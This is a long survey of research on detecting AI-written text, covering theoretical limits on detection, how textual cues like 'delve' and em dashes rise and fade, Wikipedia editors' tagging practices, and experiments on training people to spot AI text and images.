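People may not be able to learn to use every cue that a classifier can. Readers can spot a typing error, but few can tell that one paragraph has slightly more punctuation than another, and nobody can add up hundreds of small differences in word frequency while reading. The best evidence that people can use much of the information a classifier finds comes from those who have done it, such as the expert readers whom Russell and colleagues tested.

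### The limit on any judge

If we know how far human and AI texts differ, we can calculate how well the best possible judge would do. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) explains this with two lotteries, one that draws human texts and one that draws AI texts. Each assigns a probability to every possible text. The total variation distance (TV) between the lotteries is half the sum, over all possible texts, of the absolute difference between the two probabilities. It is 0 if the lotteries are identical and 1 if no text could come from both.

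TV also equals the largest gap between the probabilities that the two lotteries assign to any set of texts. One such set contains all the texts that a particular judge calls AI. The judge's hit rate is the AI lottery's probability for this set, and the false alarm rate is the human lottery's. The hit rate can therefore exceed the false alarm rate by at most TV. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, used this to set a limit on the AUROC of any judge:

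AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

On a plot of hit rate against false alarm rate, the best possible curve starts at a hit rate of TV, rises diagonally until it reaches 1 and then stays flat. The formula gives the area under that curve. If TV is 0.2, the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02, or 0.68, so even a perfect judge could find the AI text in no more than 68 percent of pairs. If the judge instead sees one text at a time, and half of the texts are AI-written, Schnell's formula for the smallest possible error, (1 − TV)/2, gives 40 percent, so a perfect judge would be right 60 percent of the time.

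Accusing someone of cheating requires a much larger total variation distance between AI and human writing. To catch 90 percent of AI essays while wrongly accusing only 1 percent of human authors, a judge needs that distance to be at least 0.89.

None of this shows how large TV is. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that it shrinks as models improve, and offer two pieces of evidence. In artificial sequences of three tokens (the words or parts of words that a model processes), larger networks came closer to the true probabilities. When they compared web text with GPT-2's output, estimated TV was lower for larger versions of the model. But to make the second calculation possible, they replaced every token with one of only five labels. This discards most of the ways texts can differ, so two collections can become more alike in their labels while their words remain easy to tell apart.

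*Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) argues that detection will be possible only temporarily, because models are trained to match human text. This describes the early stage of training, when a model learns to predict what people wrote. Companies then train it further to give answers that users and evaluators prefer, and those answers may not resemble typical human writing.

The formula also gives a minimum for TV when a detection result is good. The AUROC of 0.82 on the German chat messages requires a TV of at least 0.4. On GPT-4o's articles, the hit rate of Russell and colleagues' experts exceeded their false alarm rate by about 0.89, so TV must be at least that large there. For Gemini 4 Carbon and the documents that Desai and colleagues used, the minimum is about 0.97. Sampling error makes these minimums approximate, but they leave little doubt that human and AI texts of several hundred words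 still differed greatly in late 2026. The theorem is correct, but it does not yet explain why ordinary readers fail to tell texts of that length apart.

### More text and repeated samples

TV also depends on how much text the judge has. In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) responded to the limit with the example of a social media account. One post may reveal almost nothing, but unless the two sources are identical, the TV between collections of posts grows towards 1 as the collections get larger. The number of posts needed to tell the sources apart is proportional to 1/TV², where TV is the distance for a single post, so halving that distance quadruples the number needed.

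If the evidence from each post follows two bell curves of equal width, d' grows with the square root of the number of posts. A TV of 0.2 then means a d' of about 0.5 for one post, and the best judge is right 60 percent of the time. With 16 posts, d' is about 2 and accuracy rises to 84 percent. With 25 posts, it reaches 90 percent. This assumes that the posts are independent, that one author wrote them all and that the judge combines the evidence perfectly, which someone scrolling through an account is very unlikely to do.

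Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, tested how text length affects detection, using three older automatic detectors and text from two small open-weight models. They set the detectors to wrongly flag about 5 percent of human texts. The detectors caught only 3 to 11 percent of AI texts at 10 tokens and 36 to 59 percent at 200 tokens, while the best detector's d' rose from about 0.3 to 1.7. These results don't set an upper limit on how well short AI texts can be detected. The people who judged Laubrock's 25-word messages did much better than the detectors did at 30 tokens, though on different material.

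Schnell points out that the limit and the reply are compatible, because the limit applies to a fixed amount of evidence and the reply describes what happens when a judge gets more. The reply is useful to a platform that investigates a network of accounts, but much less useful to someone who receives a single short email or to a teacher with one essay. A person in a live chat can ask for more evidence, but Jones and Bergen's interrogators gained little against the best models when their conversations grew from five minutes to fifteen. Schnell also warns that longer texts may not reduce the error to zero without further assumptions about how the two kinds of writing differ.

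His other objection is that neither human nor AI writing is a single, fixed lottery. A novelist, a schoolchild and a scientist writing in a second language draw from different distributions, and a model's output changes with its version and prompt. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) notes that human writing is harder to sample than AI writing, because anyone can query an AI system to learn what its output looks like. Not knowing the range of human writing leads to false alarms.

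Schnell describes a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues in which seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61.3 percent of 91 English essays by non-native speakers as AI-written. The flagged essays tended to use predictable wording, which the detectors treated as a sign of AI. Jiang and colleagues later built detectors for essays from an American graduate admissions test. These separated human essays from ChatGPT's almost perfectly, and the researchers found no disadvantage for non-native writers. Because the essays and detectors were different, this doesn't directly test why the earlier detectors failed. It does suggest that the human and AI essays differed all along, and that the earlier detectors relied on a cue that was unsuitable for non-native writers.

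## How the cues to AI writing go out of date

Human readers also rely on cues that don't reliably separate AI text from human text. Some never did. Others worked for a year or two and then stopped, and readers have to keep replacing these as they expire.

### Cues that were wrong from the start

Much of what researchers know about false cues comes from six experiments with 4,600 people, reported in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2023). Participants read short self-descriptions written for dating, freelance work or Airbnb host profiles. In the main experiments, half the texts came from real profiles and half came from versions of GPT-2 or GPT-3 that the researchers had trained further on tens of thousands of real profiles.

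In the three main experiments, participants were right 50 to 52 percent of the time. Neither a cash bonus for accuracy nor immediate feedback after each answer made a difference. But participants agreed with one another slightly more often than chance, so they were not answering at random. Since their accuracy was so close to chance, their shared beliefs must have been largely mistaken.

To find these beliefs, the researchers compared the features that predicted participants' suspicions with those that predicted the real author. Participants took first-person pronouns, contractions and family topics as signs of a human writer, but the pronouns and family topics had no significant link with either kind of author. Other cues indicated the opposite of what participants believed, as the table shows.

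| Feature of the profile | Change in the odds that readers suspected AI | Change in the odds that AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | +11% | +23% |
| Repetitive content | +8% | +47% |
| Conversational words | −5% | −10% |
| Grammatical problems | +5% | −15% |
| Rare word pairs | +4% | −33% |

Readers were right about the first three features, though they gave repetition far too little weight. They were wrong to expect grammatical mistakes and unusual phrases from a machine, since both were more common in human profiles.

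People could notice the valid cues when asked about them directly. The researchers had 1,300 other people mark which profiles seemed nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical. A simple rule then classified a profile as AI-written if at least one of its two or three raters had found it nonsensical or repetitive. The rule was right 58.8 percent of the time, while participants who had to say whether a person or an AI wrote each profile were right 51.7 percent of the time. The comparison slightly favors the rule, which combined several readers' impressions of each profile, but it suggests that the false cues led participants to overlook some useful ones.

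But participants shared these beliefs only weakly. Agreement between them was 0.07 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and a statistical model of their cues predicted only 57.6 percent of their answers. Much of how each participant judged the texts was therefore individual or arbitrary.

### Text chosen to fit readers' beliefs

Even readers' weak beliefs could be exploited. For the other three experiments, Jakesch and colleagues generated many new profiles and used programs trained on the earlier participants' answers to predict which ones readers would take for human. They kept the top fifth and drew 100 profiles from it for each setting. New participants judged these alongside ordinary AI profiles and real ones.

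Participants judged 65.7 percent of the selected AI profiles to be human, compared with 51.6 percent of the ordinary AI profiles and 51.7 percent of the real ones. Among job profiles, they judged 71 percent of the selected texts to be human. Counting every answer other than "human" as a suspicion of AI, as the researchers did, gives a d' of almost exactly 0 for ordinary AI profiles and about −0.36 for the selected ones.

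The researchers only chose among outputs of the same models, so they did not need a better language model. Someone who knows what readers expect of a human can therefore mislead them with little effort. Annotator 3, the expert who trusted informal language, could be misled in the same way.

Jakesch and colleagues propose "AI accents" as a remedy. Developers would make models write in a recognisable dialect and avoid informal speech, so that readers' intuitions about machines would become correct. A company would lose little if its customer service chatbot sounded like a machine. But this would do little to prevent fraud, because a fraudster can run an open-weight model with no accent or tell a model to drop the accent.

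Chatbots soon began to use certain words, punctuation and sentence patterns unusually often. Unlike family topics in a dating profile, these were valid cues to AI writing for a time.

### Four ways a valid cue decays

Suppose a reader answers "AI" whenever a cue appears. The hit rate is the share of AI texts that contain the cue, and the false alarm rate is the share of human texts that contain it. The cue becomes less useful as the two rates converge, which can happen because AI text changes or human text does.

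The most obvious reason cues go out of date is the release of a new model. Text length helped readers recognise GPT-4's answers in the short-story experiments but hardly helped with GPT-5's. Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing, which volunteers maintain to help editors find undisclosed AI text, sorts overused words by period, with dates the volunteers call rough. The list for GPT-4, covering 2023 and early 2024, includes "delve", "tapestry" and "testament". The list for GPT-5 has only four words, such as "highlighting" and "showcasing". The words for GPT-6, from mid-2026, are mostly new and much plainer, including "quietly", "steady" and "dependable", and almost none of the GPT-4 words remain.

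Users can also remove a cue without any change in the model, by asking for another style or editing the result. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) describes Humanizer, a set of instructions for AI agents that turns Wikipedia's list into numbered patterns to remove from a text. By early November 2026, over 63,400 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had starred it. Improving a public list of cues therefore also helps people who want to avoid detection. Wikipedia's volunteers ask editors not to fix only the signs, because that could make AI text harder to find.

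Meanwhile, human writers pick up AI habits. A study of podcasts and academic talks by Yakura and colleagues, cited in Mezeklieva's *Machine Speech, Human Speech* (2026), found that after ChatGPT's release, spoken use of words that ChatGPT uses unusually often grew by roughly 25 to 50 percent per year. The growth extended to unscripted conversation, so people reading AI-written scripts aloud cannot explain all of it. When a cue spreads to human writers, it produces more false alarms, even if models use it as often as before.

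Other writers instead drop habits that have come to look like signs of AI. Mezeklieva reports that people on social media describe giving up "delve" or the em dash for this reason. While writing their own paper, Morgenstern and colleagues became "hyper-aware" of every em dash, every list of three and every use of "highlight" as a verb.

When people avoid a habit associated with AI writing, the habit should at first become a more reliable cue, because fewer human texts will contain it. The people whose writing is still mistaken for AI's will be those who haven't heard that the habit is suspect or who refuse to give it up. The cue may not stay more reliable, though, because companies train later models on new human writing and human feedback, from which the models can learn to avoid the same habit.

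Mezeklieva simulated this contest in an experiment. Participants took turns editing a news article to make it look more human than the output of a simulated language model, which had incorporated the previous participants' edits. In every planned round, they still found changes that they thought made the article look more human. The articles' vocabulary became steadily less varied, but their sentence structure showed no comparable trend. Participants judged their own edits, so the experiment doesn't show that other readers would have found the articles more human. It does suggest that people who write knowing they may be suspected of using AI may end up with a narrower vocabulary.

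### The rise and fall of "delve"

"Delve" became one of the best-known signs of ChatGPT's style. Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, counted it and other suspect words in 14,262 papers from CHI, the largest conference on how people use computers. "Delve" and its other forms appeared 0.07 times per 10,000 words in 2022, 0.64 times in 2024 and 0.06 times in 2026. Authors submit papers the September before the conference, so use of the word rose within a year of ChatGPT's release and had fallen back to about its 2022 rate by September 2025.

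The rise was nearly as large in papers that never mentioned language models, so quotations from chatbots can't fully explain it. Yet "delve" was never much use for judging a single paper. Even at the 2024 rate, a typical paper of nearly 11,000 words would contain it less than once on average, so its absence was no reason to think that an author had worked without AI.

The reason "delve" disappeared is less clear. Authors may have learned to avoid it, or newer models may have stopped producing it. Kosch and colleagues favour the second explanation. They argue that authors who were removing AI vocabulary from their papers would have removed all of it, but only some of the suspect words declined. "Intricate", "realm" and "showcase" followed the same path as "delve", while "underscore" rose from 0.12 per 10,000 words to 0.83 in 2024 and 1.23 in 2026.

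Authors may avoid only the words that people mock most, which weakens this argument. Mezeklieva cites work by Geng and Trotta in which "delve" declined after it became notorious, while "significant", which people discussed less, kept rising. She presents this as a possible sign of deliberate avoidance. A decline in only some words therefore fits both explanations. According to Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing, ChatGPT itself used "delve" less from late 2024 and far less in 2025, which gives some support to Kosch and colleagues. Counts from published papers cannot show which explanation is right, but researchers could give the same writing tasks to successive models and see when each word disappears.

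Either way, the return to the 2022 level is some evidence against the third kind of decay, at least for "delve" among CHI authors. If many of them had adopted the word as a lasting habit, it should have stayed more common after the models dropped it, unless they later gave it up too.

A program or reader that still looks for the AI vocabulary of 2024 will find less AI text each year, even if people use AI as much as before. Kosch and colleagues tested 17 words suspected of being signs of AI writing. By 2024, 11 of them had more than doubled in frequency, but by 2026, 7 of those 11 had fallen below their original rate.

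### The em dash

The em dash, a long dash that sets off part of a sentence, had a different history. Czuma (2026), in *em—ergence of the em—dash*, looked for it in the Discussion sections of 69,632 papers on medRxiv, a website where health researchers post papers before peer review. In that section, authors interpret their results and have the most freedom in how they write.

Before ChatGPT's release, 4.2 percent of these sections contained at least one em dash. The share was 4.4 percent in 2023, then rose to 8.0 percent in 2024 and 20.3 percent in 2025. It peaked at 23.5 percent in the third quarter of 2025 and was 20.9 percent in the first four months of 2026. The em dash was therefore not yet a useful sign of AI writing in 2023, at least in health research.

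Czuma checked two other explanations for the increase. One was that em dashes were already coming into fashion, but they did not become more common between 2020 and late 2022. The other was that the website had changed how it converted files, but that should also have added em dashes to routine sections such as data availability statements, where they remained almost absent. AI is the most likely cause, although the study could not prove it.

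Czuma insists that the increase, which is measured across many papers, cannot identify an author who used AI. The em dash is a poor cue for individual papers. In 2025, the Discussion contained an em dash in 32.1 percent of papers whose authors declared that they had used AI to prepare the text, and in 19.9 percent of the rest. A reader who treated every em dash as a sign of AI would have missed about two thirds of the declared users. These rates give a d' of about 0.4. The true figure for AI against human writing could be higher, because many authors who used AI surely didn't declare it. But a declaration can also cover anything from a translation to a full draft, so the two groups don't cleanly separate AI from human writing.

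Em dashes became more common on the web too. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) counted about 6 per 10,000 words in early 2023 and 11 in early 2026 on pages published after ChatGPT's release. Most of this growth came after 2024. Over the same period, the "not just X, but Y" pattern nearly tripled and a group of typical AI words more than doubled, though the words made most of their gain within the first year and have changed little since. The earliest figures need caution because only about 10 to 15 percent of the sampled pages gave a publication date, according to Pew Research Center, which carried out the analysis. Bestvater and colleagues point out, as Czuma does, that people also use all these features, so none proves who wrote a particular text.

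The em dash may already be a weaker cue in new text. *StoryScope* found far fewer dashes in fiction by GPT-5.4, and Wikipedia's volunteers report that GPT-6 uses full stops and commas much more. Such changes appear in published writing only after a delay. At CHI, dashes of all kinds reached their highest rate on record in the 2026 papers, which authors had submitted the previous September. Someone who learns the cues from recently published text may therefore be learning to recognise a model that people have stopped using.

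### What Wikipedia editors look for

Most research on cues comes from experiments in which researchers ask participants to look for AI text. Wikipedia editors do this unprompted as part of their work, tagging pages they believe contain AI text. Morgenstern and colleagues collected all 11,882 tags from October 2024 to September 2026, 6,046 of which included a reason. They also surveyed 74 high school and university students in Vermont about what makes a text seem AI-written.

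The two groups often named opposite cues. Students thought AI writing was neutral and unemotional, with a "refusal to commit to an opinion". Wikipedia editors complained of promotional, opinionated and over-enthusiastic prose. The researchers explain this by the different settings. Friends expect each other to have feelings and opinions, while encyclopedia writers are supposed to keep theirs out, so each group became suspicious of text that did not suit its setting.

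Both groups could be right, because a chatbot may well be too bland for a conversation between friends and too enthusiastic for an encyclopedia. In that case, a reader still could not rely on a cue from one setting in the other, much as the small model that Laubrock trained on news did badly on chat messages.

The contradictions among the students are harder to defend. Some looked for flowery language and long sentences, others for plain vocabulary and short sentences, and they disagreed about whether grammatical mistakes or their absence pointed to AI. One student described AI writing as both extremely formal grammatically and full of grammatical errors. The students may have had different models or prompts in mind, but anyone who accepts all these cues can find a reason to suspect almost any text. More than 90 percent of the students still said they could recognise AI writing at least sometimes.

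The reasons the Wikipedia editors gave for their tags also changed. Between December 2025 and September 2026, the share that named a feature of the text fell from about 80 percent to under 20 percent. Editors instead linked to the advice page or, increasingly, to a noticeboard where others had already discussed AI problems. A link to the noticeboard usually doesn't identify anything in the text that a later reader could check. Three editors placed 70 percent of the thousands of tags, so the tags don't represent thousands of independent judgements.

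Morgenstern and colleagues show which cues people use and how communities pass them on. They did not test whether the tagged pages contained AI text, so we don't know from their study how often the editors were right.

Many of these editors cite Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing, which claims less than some uses of it imply. In October 2025, according to FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025), the page told readers they could keep using em dashes and warned that signs involving punctuation and formatting might not apply outside Wikipedia. A year later, the page still describes its contents as observations, and notes that human writers produce many of the same patterns because models learned from human writing. It tells editors not to rely too much on their own judgement, or solely on automatic detectors. It says that one or two suspect words may be a coincidence,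 but that a large number of them together is strong evidence.

Some of the most common signs it gives for October 2026 have little to do with prose style. They include AI-written edit summaries and Markdown, a formatting code that chatbots use and Wikipedia does not. These can be excellent evidence that someone pasted text from a chatbot, but they are easy to remove, and readers of ordinary emails or news reports will seldom see them.

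### Cues that may last longer

If the words and punctuation typical of AI writing change with each model, readers might do better to look for vagueness, uniform structure and a lack of concrete detail. These cues can be expected to last because a language model learns which continuations are likely, and generic statements fit more subjects than specific ones do. In an example invented by Wikipedia's volunteers, a model might describe the man who built the first device for coupling trains as "a revolutionary titan of industry", which is grander but would suit thousands of other people.

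The annotators in Wang and colleagues' study and the models that Desai and colleagues tested both associated concrete detail with human writers. This agreement is encouraging, but the evidence for it comes mostly from judges' explanations, which can be unreliable.

Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing lists the "challenges" section as an example of uniform structure. In these sections, an article admits that its subject faces difficulties and then ends on a hopeful note. The page's examples date from December 2023 to July 2026, which is a long time for a sign of AI writing to last. Several of the earlier examples use the opening formula "Despite its...", but the latest one does not, so the structure has lasted longer than the wording. However, volunteers chose these examples because they fit the pattern. Showing that the cue still works would require counting how often such sections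 appear in both human and AI articles from each year.

Counts from published papers give less support to uniformity as a cue. Kosch and colleagues found that sentence lengths at CHI varied as much in 2024 to 2026 as in the three years before, and that vocabulary became more varied. Phrases shared between papers became slightly more common from 2021 to 2025, but the increase began before authors had ChatGPT and disappeared in 2026. Raw AI output could still be uniform, since many CHI authors edit what a model gives them or don't use one at all, but readers can't count on that uniformity surviving editing.

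Cues in the content of a text can also go out of date. Nonsensical content was one of the few valid cues in the profiles by GPT-2 and GPT-3, but a reader who relies on it now will miss nearly all text from a leading model of 2026. Users can also ask a model for concrete detail, and prompts to avoid vagueness and other faults roughly halved the sensitivity of Wang and colleagues' annotators.

It is therefore plausible that some cues last, but this is largely untested. A good test would give the same assignments to human writers and to each new model over several years, prompting the models both with and without instructions to sound human, and measure how well each cue distinguishes AI writing from human writing. Zhao and colleagues ran a similar test on a dozen features of short answers, but with only two models.

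Concrete detail is in one way a better cue than a favourite word, because a model cannot always supply it truthfully. If a model knows nothing about a village fair and is told to mention the weather, the prizes and the winner's name, it will have to make them up. This will fool readers who count details, but readers who can check them still have a chance of recognising the text as AI-written.

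## Whether training improves detection of AI text

If readers miss AI text because they rely on false or outdated cues, teaching them better cues could help. Researchers have tried instructions, worked examples, a game and immediate feedback. Scores often rise a little after training, but some experiments cannot show whether readers got better at telling AI text from human text or just answered "AI" more often.

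Readers' bias toward answering "human" already complicated the results when the models were much weaker. In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (2019), half the passages came from GPT-2, yet crowd workers cast over 70 percent of their "definitely" votes for "human". The researchers then tested a group they called expert raters, who cast 52.1 percent of such votes for "human" and were right more than 70 percent of the time on the longest excerpts. Because the two groups were different people, the comparison doesn't show what training would have done for the crowd workers.

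### Instructions, examples and pairs

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) first tested whether 390 untrained crowd workers could tell GPT-3's text from human writing. Each worker judged five stories, local news reports or recipes of a little over 100 words. They were right 49.9 percent of the time. Some thought a person must have written GPT-3's story about a pirate who wanted to be at home with his wife and son, because a machine could not have written about that.

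Another 1,170 workers did the same task after one of three short exercises. The first group read instructions to look for repetition and factual errors, and not to be misled by grammar, spelling or style. The second group practised on three passages, and after each answer they saw the true author and an explanation of the clues. The third group had to pick the machine's passage from each of three pairs. Each pair matched one of the same three passages with a passage from the other source that began with the same prompt.

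The table averages the results for the three genres. The paper gives the hit rate and the share of texts that readers called human. Half the texts were human-written, so those two figures are enough to estimate the false alarm rate, d' and c.

| Training | Correct | Called human | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 65% | 36% | 35% | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| Instructions | 52% | 63% | 39% | 35% | 0.11 | 0.33 |
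| Examples | 55% | 56% | 50% | 39% | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Paired comparisons | 53% | 52% | 50% | 45% | 0.13 | 0.06 |

Training with examples and training with paired comparisons each raised the share of AI texts that readers correctly identified by about 14 percentage points, so the two methods would have looked equally effective in a test with only AI texts. With the examples, the share of human texts mislabelled as AI rose by only 4 points, so readers had become somewhat better at telling the texts apart as well as more willing to answer "AI". With the paired comparisons, that share rose by 10 points, and most of the change came from readers' greater willingness to answer "AI". This mainly corrected the strong bias towards "human" seen in untrained readers, but readers learned little about GPT-3's writing.

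Only the examples improved overall accuracy by a statistically significant amount, and the gain was not significant for any single genre. It was largest for stories, where the hit rate rose from 36 to 53 percent while false alarms stayed at about 40 percent. On news reports, accuracy rose by only 2 points. Clark and colleagues suggest that the examples helped readers stop believing that machines cannot write creatively. The untrained readers came from an earlier round of the experiment, so the groups may also have differed in other ways.

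Readers' explanations changed more than their accuracy. After the examples, half of the reasons they gave concerned the content of the text, up from a quarter, and fewer concerned grammar and style. "Definitely" answers rose from about 50 to 65 percent, while accuracy rose only 5 points, so the exercise may have left some readers more overconfident.

### A game about where the machine takes over

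In *Real or Fake Text?*, Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) turned detection into a game. Players saw a passage of up to ten sentences, one sentence at a time. A human had always written the first sentence, and in most passages a language model, usually a version of GPT-2, took over partway through. After each sentence, players said whether a human or a machine had written it. Once they said "machine", the round ended and they saw who had written each sentence. They earned 5 points for stopping at the first machine sentence, one point fewer for each sentence they were late, and nothing for stopping too early.

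The players were students in two sections of a university course on AI. One section received a fixed amount of course credit for playing. The other received credit in proportion to points scored, along with a detailed guide to the mistakes models make. Scores rose with the number of rounds played in the section that had the guide (a correlation of 0.42), but not in the fixed-credit section (−0.06). The researchers conclude that people can learn to detect AI text.

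The second class probably learned something, but it's unclear whether the guide or the reward was responsible, because its students received both. Students who said they had read the guide scored higher, but keener students may have been more likely to read it. The researchers also compared two existing classes, which may have differed from the start.

The scores also cannot separate sensitivity from the criterion. Players earned nothing for stopping before the switch but could still earn points for stopping after it, so they could raise their scores just by waiting longer. If the switch is equally likely at each position, a player who always stops at the tenth sentence, without reading anything, averages about 1.5 points, compared with 1.31 for random guessing and 2.08 for the actual players. Some students discovered this trick, and Dugan and colleagues removed the suspicious rounds, but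 a student who merely became more patient would have been hard to identify.

In some rounds, the passage switched to an unrelated news article. The researchers expected players to find these rounds trivial, but the average score was only 2.75 out of 5. Scores evidently depended on much more than whether the switch was noticeable.

### Feedback after every answer

The best evidence that people can learn to recognise AI text comes from *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025). Its 254 participants were native Czech speakers, mostly university students and graduates, with an average age of 24. The human texts came from a collection of many kinds of Czech text, including fiction, blogs and transcribed speech. The researchers gave GPT-4o the first 500 words of each text and had it continue in the same style. They then cut the model's continuation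 and the original one to about 100 words each, which produced 672 pairs on similar topics.

Each participant judged 17 random pairs of texts. For each pair, they said which text was easier to read, which one a human had written, and how confident they were. After every answer, a randomly chosen half of the participants learned whether they had been right and saw both texts correctly labelled. The others saw only their overall result at the end. Nobody received advice about what to look for.

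| | Correct | 95% interval | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback after each pair | 65.1% | 62.4 to 67.8% | 0.55 |
| No feedback until the end | 55.4% | 52.0 to 58.7% | 0.19 |

These averages understate what people had learned by the end because they include the first few pairs, when participants had received little or no feedback. In the feedback group, the odds of a correct answer rose by about 5 percent with each pair, which raised accuracy from roughly 54 percent at the beginning to 75 percent at the end, or a final d' of about 0.95. This estimate is rough because the results varied a great deal between pairs. The group without feedback did not improve.

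To choose correctly more often, participants had to learn something about how the two texts differed. A general lean towards answering "AI" cannot explain the gain, because the test was forced-choice. Memorising texts cannot explain it either, because each pair was new and the genres varied.

Practice without feedback seems to do little. The readers in the study by Kalashnikova and colleagues hardly improved with practice. Frequent use of AI didn't help the Czech participants either, with or without feedback. The experts in the study by Russell and colleagues did well without feedback during the experiment, but they had been selected for accuracy. Their jobs may also have given them hundreds of correctly labelled examples, since an editor who revises ChatGPT's drafts knows that ChatGPT wrote them.

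Feedback made no difference in Jakesch and colleagues' study, where people judged single profiles, perhaps because the models' extra training on real profiles left fewer valid cues to find. The Czech participants could also compare two texts on the same subject, which makes differences in style easier to notice. No experiment has varied these conditions separately, so it's uncertain which matters most.

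### False beliefs and misplaced confidence

Much of the Czech participants' learning seems to have come from correcting wrong initial assumptions. They tended to assume that the easier text to read was the human one, but they found the AI text easier in about 70 percent of pairs. Someone who always picked the harder text as the human one would therefore have been right about 70 percent of the time, slightly better than the feedback group's average.

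Feedback weakened this belief but didn't remove it. Without feedback, participants' odds of answering correctly were 7.9 times as high when they found the human text easier to read as when they found the AI text easier. With feedback, the ratio was 3.4.

Participants without feedback also seemed to expect AI text to be formal, tightly connected and full of nouns. They did well when the AI text fitted this description better than the human text, and badly when it did not. Milička and colleagues examined eight measures of style, and four of them affected this group's accuracy. Only one affected the feedback group's accuracy, and its effect was barely statistically significant. That group did better when the AI text was more general and less concerned with particular people and things, which is slight evidence that they had begun to notice vagueness, which may be one of the longer-lasting cues.

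A few participants without feedback misjudged most pairs, probably because they kept following a bad rule. Nobody in the feedback group misjudged most pairs.

Average confidence was almost the same in both groups, at 4.2 and 4.3 on a seven-point scale, but participants without feedback were right less than half the time when they gave the highest confidence rating. In the feedback group, confident answers were usually right, although the link between confidence and accuracy fell just short of statistical significance in the main analysis. This may be the most useful result for a teacher who suspects a student of cheating, because people are most likely to act on judgements they feel sure about.

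### False alarms on single texts

The Czech participants never had to judge a text on its own. This design rules out greater suspicion as an explanation, but it also leaves the effect on false alarms unknown.

Training could make people better at telling AI texts from human ones and still lead them to mistake more human texts for AI, because the same d' can come with very different false alarm rates. At the trained group's d' of 0.55, a reader with no bias toward either answer would catch 61 percent of AI texts and mistake 39 percent of human texts for AI. If training had also made the reader quicker to answer "AI", with a criterion of −0.5, those figures would be 78 and 59 percent. An unbiased reader at the untrained group's d' of 0.19 would mistake 46 percent of human texts for AI.

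Practising on pairs of texts may not make people better at judging single texts. After Clark and colleagues' readers practised on pairs, they were readier to call single texts "AI", which raised false alarms along with hits. They saw only three pairs, though, and 17 pairs might have taught them more. Some of what people learn from pairs may also be hard to use on one text. It's easy to see which of two passages reads more smoothly, but either a model or a good writer could have written a smooth passage seen on its own.

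Milička and colleagues suggest that teachers could use the experiment's software to test and improve their own judgement. If 10 of 100 essays are AI-written, a teacher with a d' of 0.55 and no bias will correctly suspect about 6 of the AI essays and wrongly suspect about 35 of the human ones. At the d' of 0.95 estimated for the end of the session, the numbers are about 7 and 29. Real essays are longer than 100 words, which should help, and a careful teacher would want much more evidence before making an accusation. But a teacher with this level of skill who avoided most of the false accusations would also miss most of the AI essays.

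### Training with images

Researchers have studied training more thoroughly with images than with text. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali and colleagues gave 32 US government analysts a 30-minute lesson on the typical faults of AI images, such as misshapen hands, waxy skin and impossible shadows. The analysts judged 40 images before the lesson and 40 others after it. Their d', a measure of how well they could tell AI images from real ones, rose by 0.36. Their tendency to answer "AI" also increased slightly (a criterion shift of −0.12), but this change was not statistically significant.

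The paper presents the lesson as unusual because it mainly helped analysts recognise real images. It reports a gain of 14.2 percentage points on real images and about 4 on AI images. These figures are inconsistent with the fall in the criterion, c. If analysts had improved that much more on real images, they would have become more willing to answer "real", and c would have risen by about 0.15.

The 14.2 points do not measure the effect of the lesson. The researchers split the images into two sets. One group of analysts saw set A before the lesson and set B after it, and the other group saw the sets in the opposite order. On real images, accuracy fell from 67 to 63 percent in the first group and rose from 61 to 71 percent in the second. The paper subtracts the first change from the second, 10 − (−4), and treats the result as the training effect. But both groups received the lesson, so the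 subtraction cancels its effect and leaves twice the difference in difficulty between the two sets.

Averaging the two changes cancels the difference in difficulty and keeps the effect of the lesson. By this method, accuracy rose by about 3 points on real images, 8 on AI images and 5.5 overall, rather than the 9 the paper reports. These gains match the published changes in d' and c, which the researchers calculated by averaging over both orders. The analysts got better at telling the images apart, but mostly by catching more AI images. Because every analyst took the lesson, there is no untrained group to show how much of the gain came from practice.

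Studies of AI-generated faces have found that training can make people more inclined to call faces fake, and can also make them better at telling real faces from fake ones. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, with 184 participants, a short session raised overall accuracy by 3.69 points, but people became worse at recognising real faces. In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, people who were shown flaws in AI faces and given feedback on practice trials did better than untrained people, both when judging single faces and when picking the AI face from a pair. Greater suspicion cannot explain all of this improvement, because being more inclined to call faces fake does not help someone choose between two faces.

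In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) taught people to attend to their overall impression of a face instead of its flaws, because a developer can correct a misshapen ear more easily than a general lack of expression. All 45 participants improved on faces they had not seen in training. Average accuracy nearly doubled, so it must have started at about 50 percent or lower, which left plenty of room for improvement. A control group that took the test twice ruled out practice as the explanation. Similar training might help readers detect AI text if it taught them to notice vagueness or evenness of tone instead of words that AI favours, but no published study seems to have tested this.

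### Whether the skill lasts and carries over to new models

None of these text-training experiments tested readers again days or weeks later. None trained readers on one model's writing and then tested them on a newer model's, and none reported both d' and c. No other published experiment on text appears to fill these gaps, and the image studies do not fill them either. Kamali and colleagues did not measure retention, and in the University of Aberdeen's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud*, Dawel says her team still needs to find out whether the training works on other kinds of AI faces.

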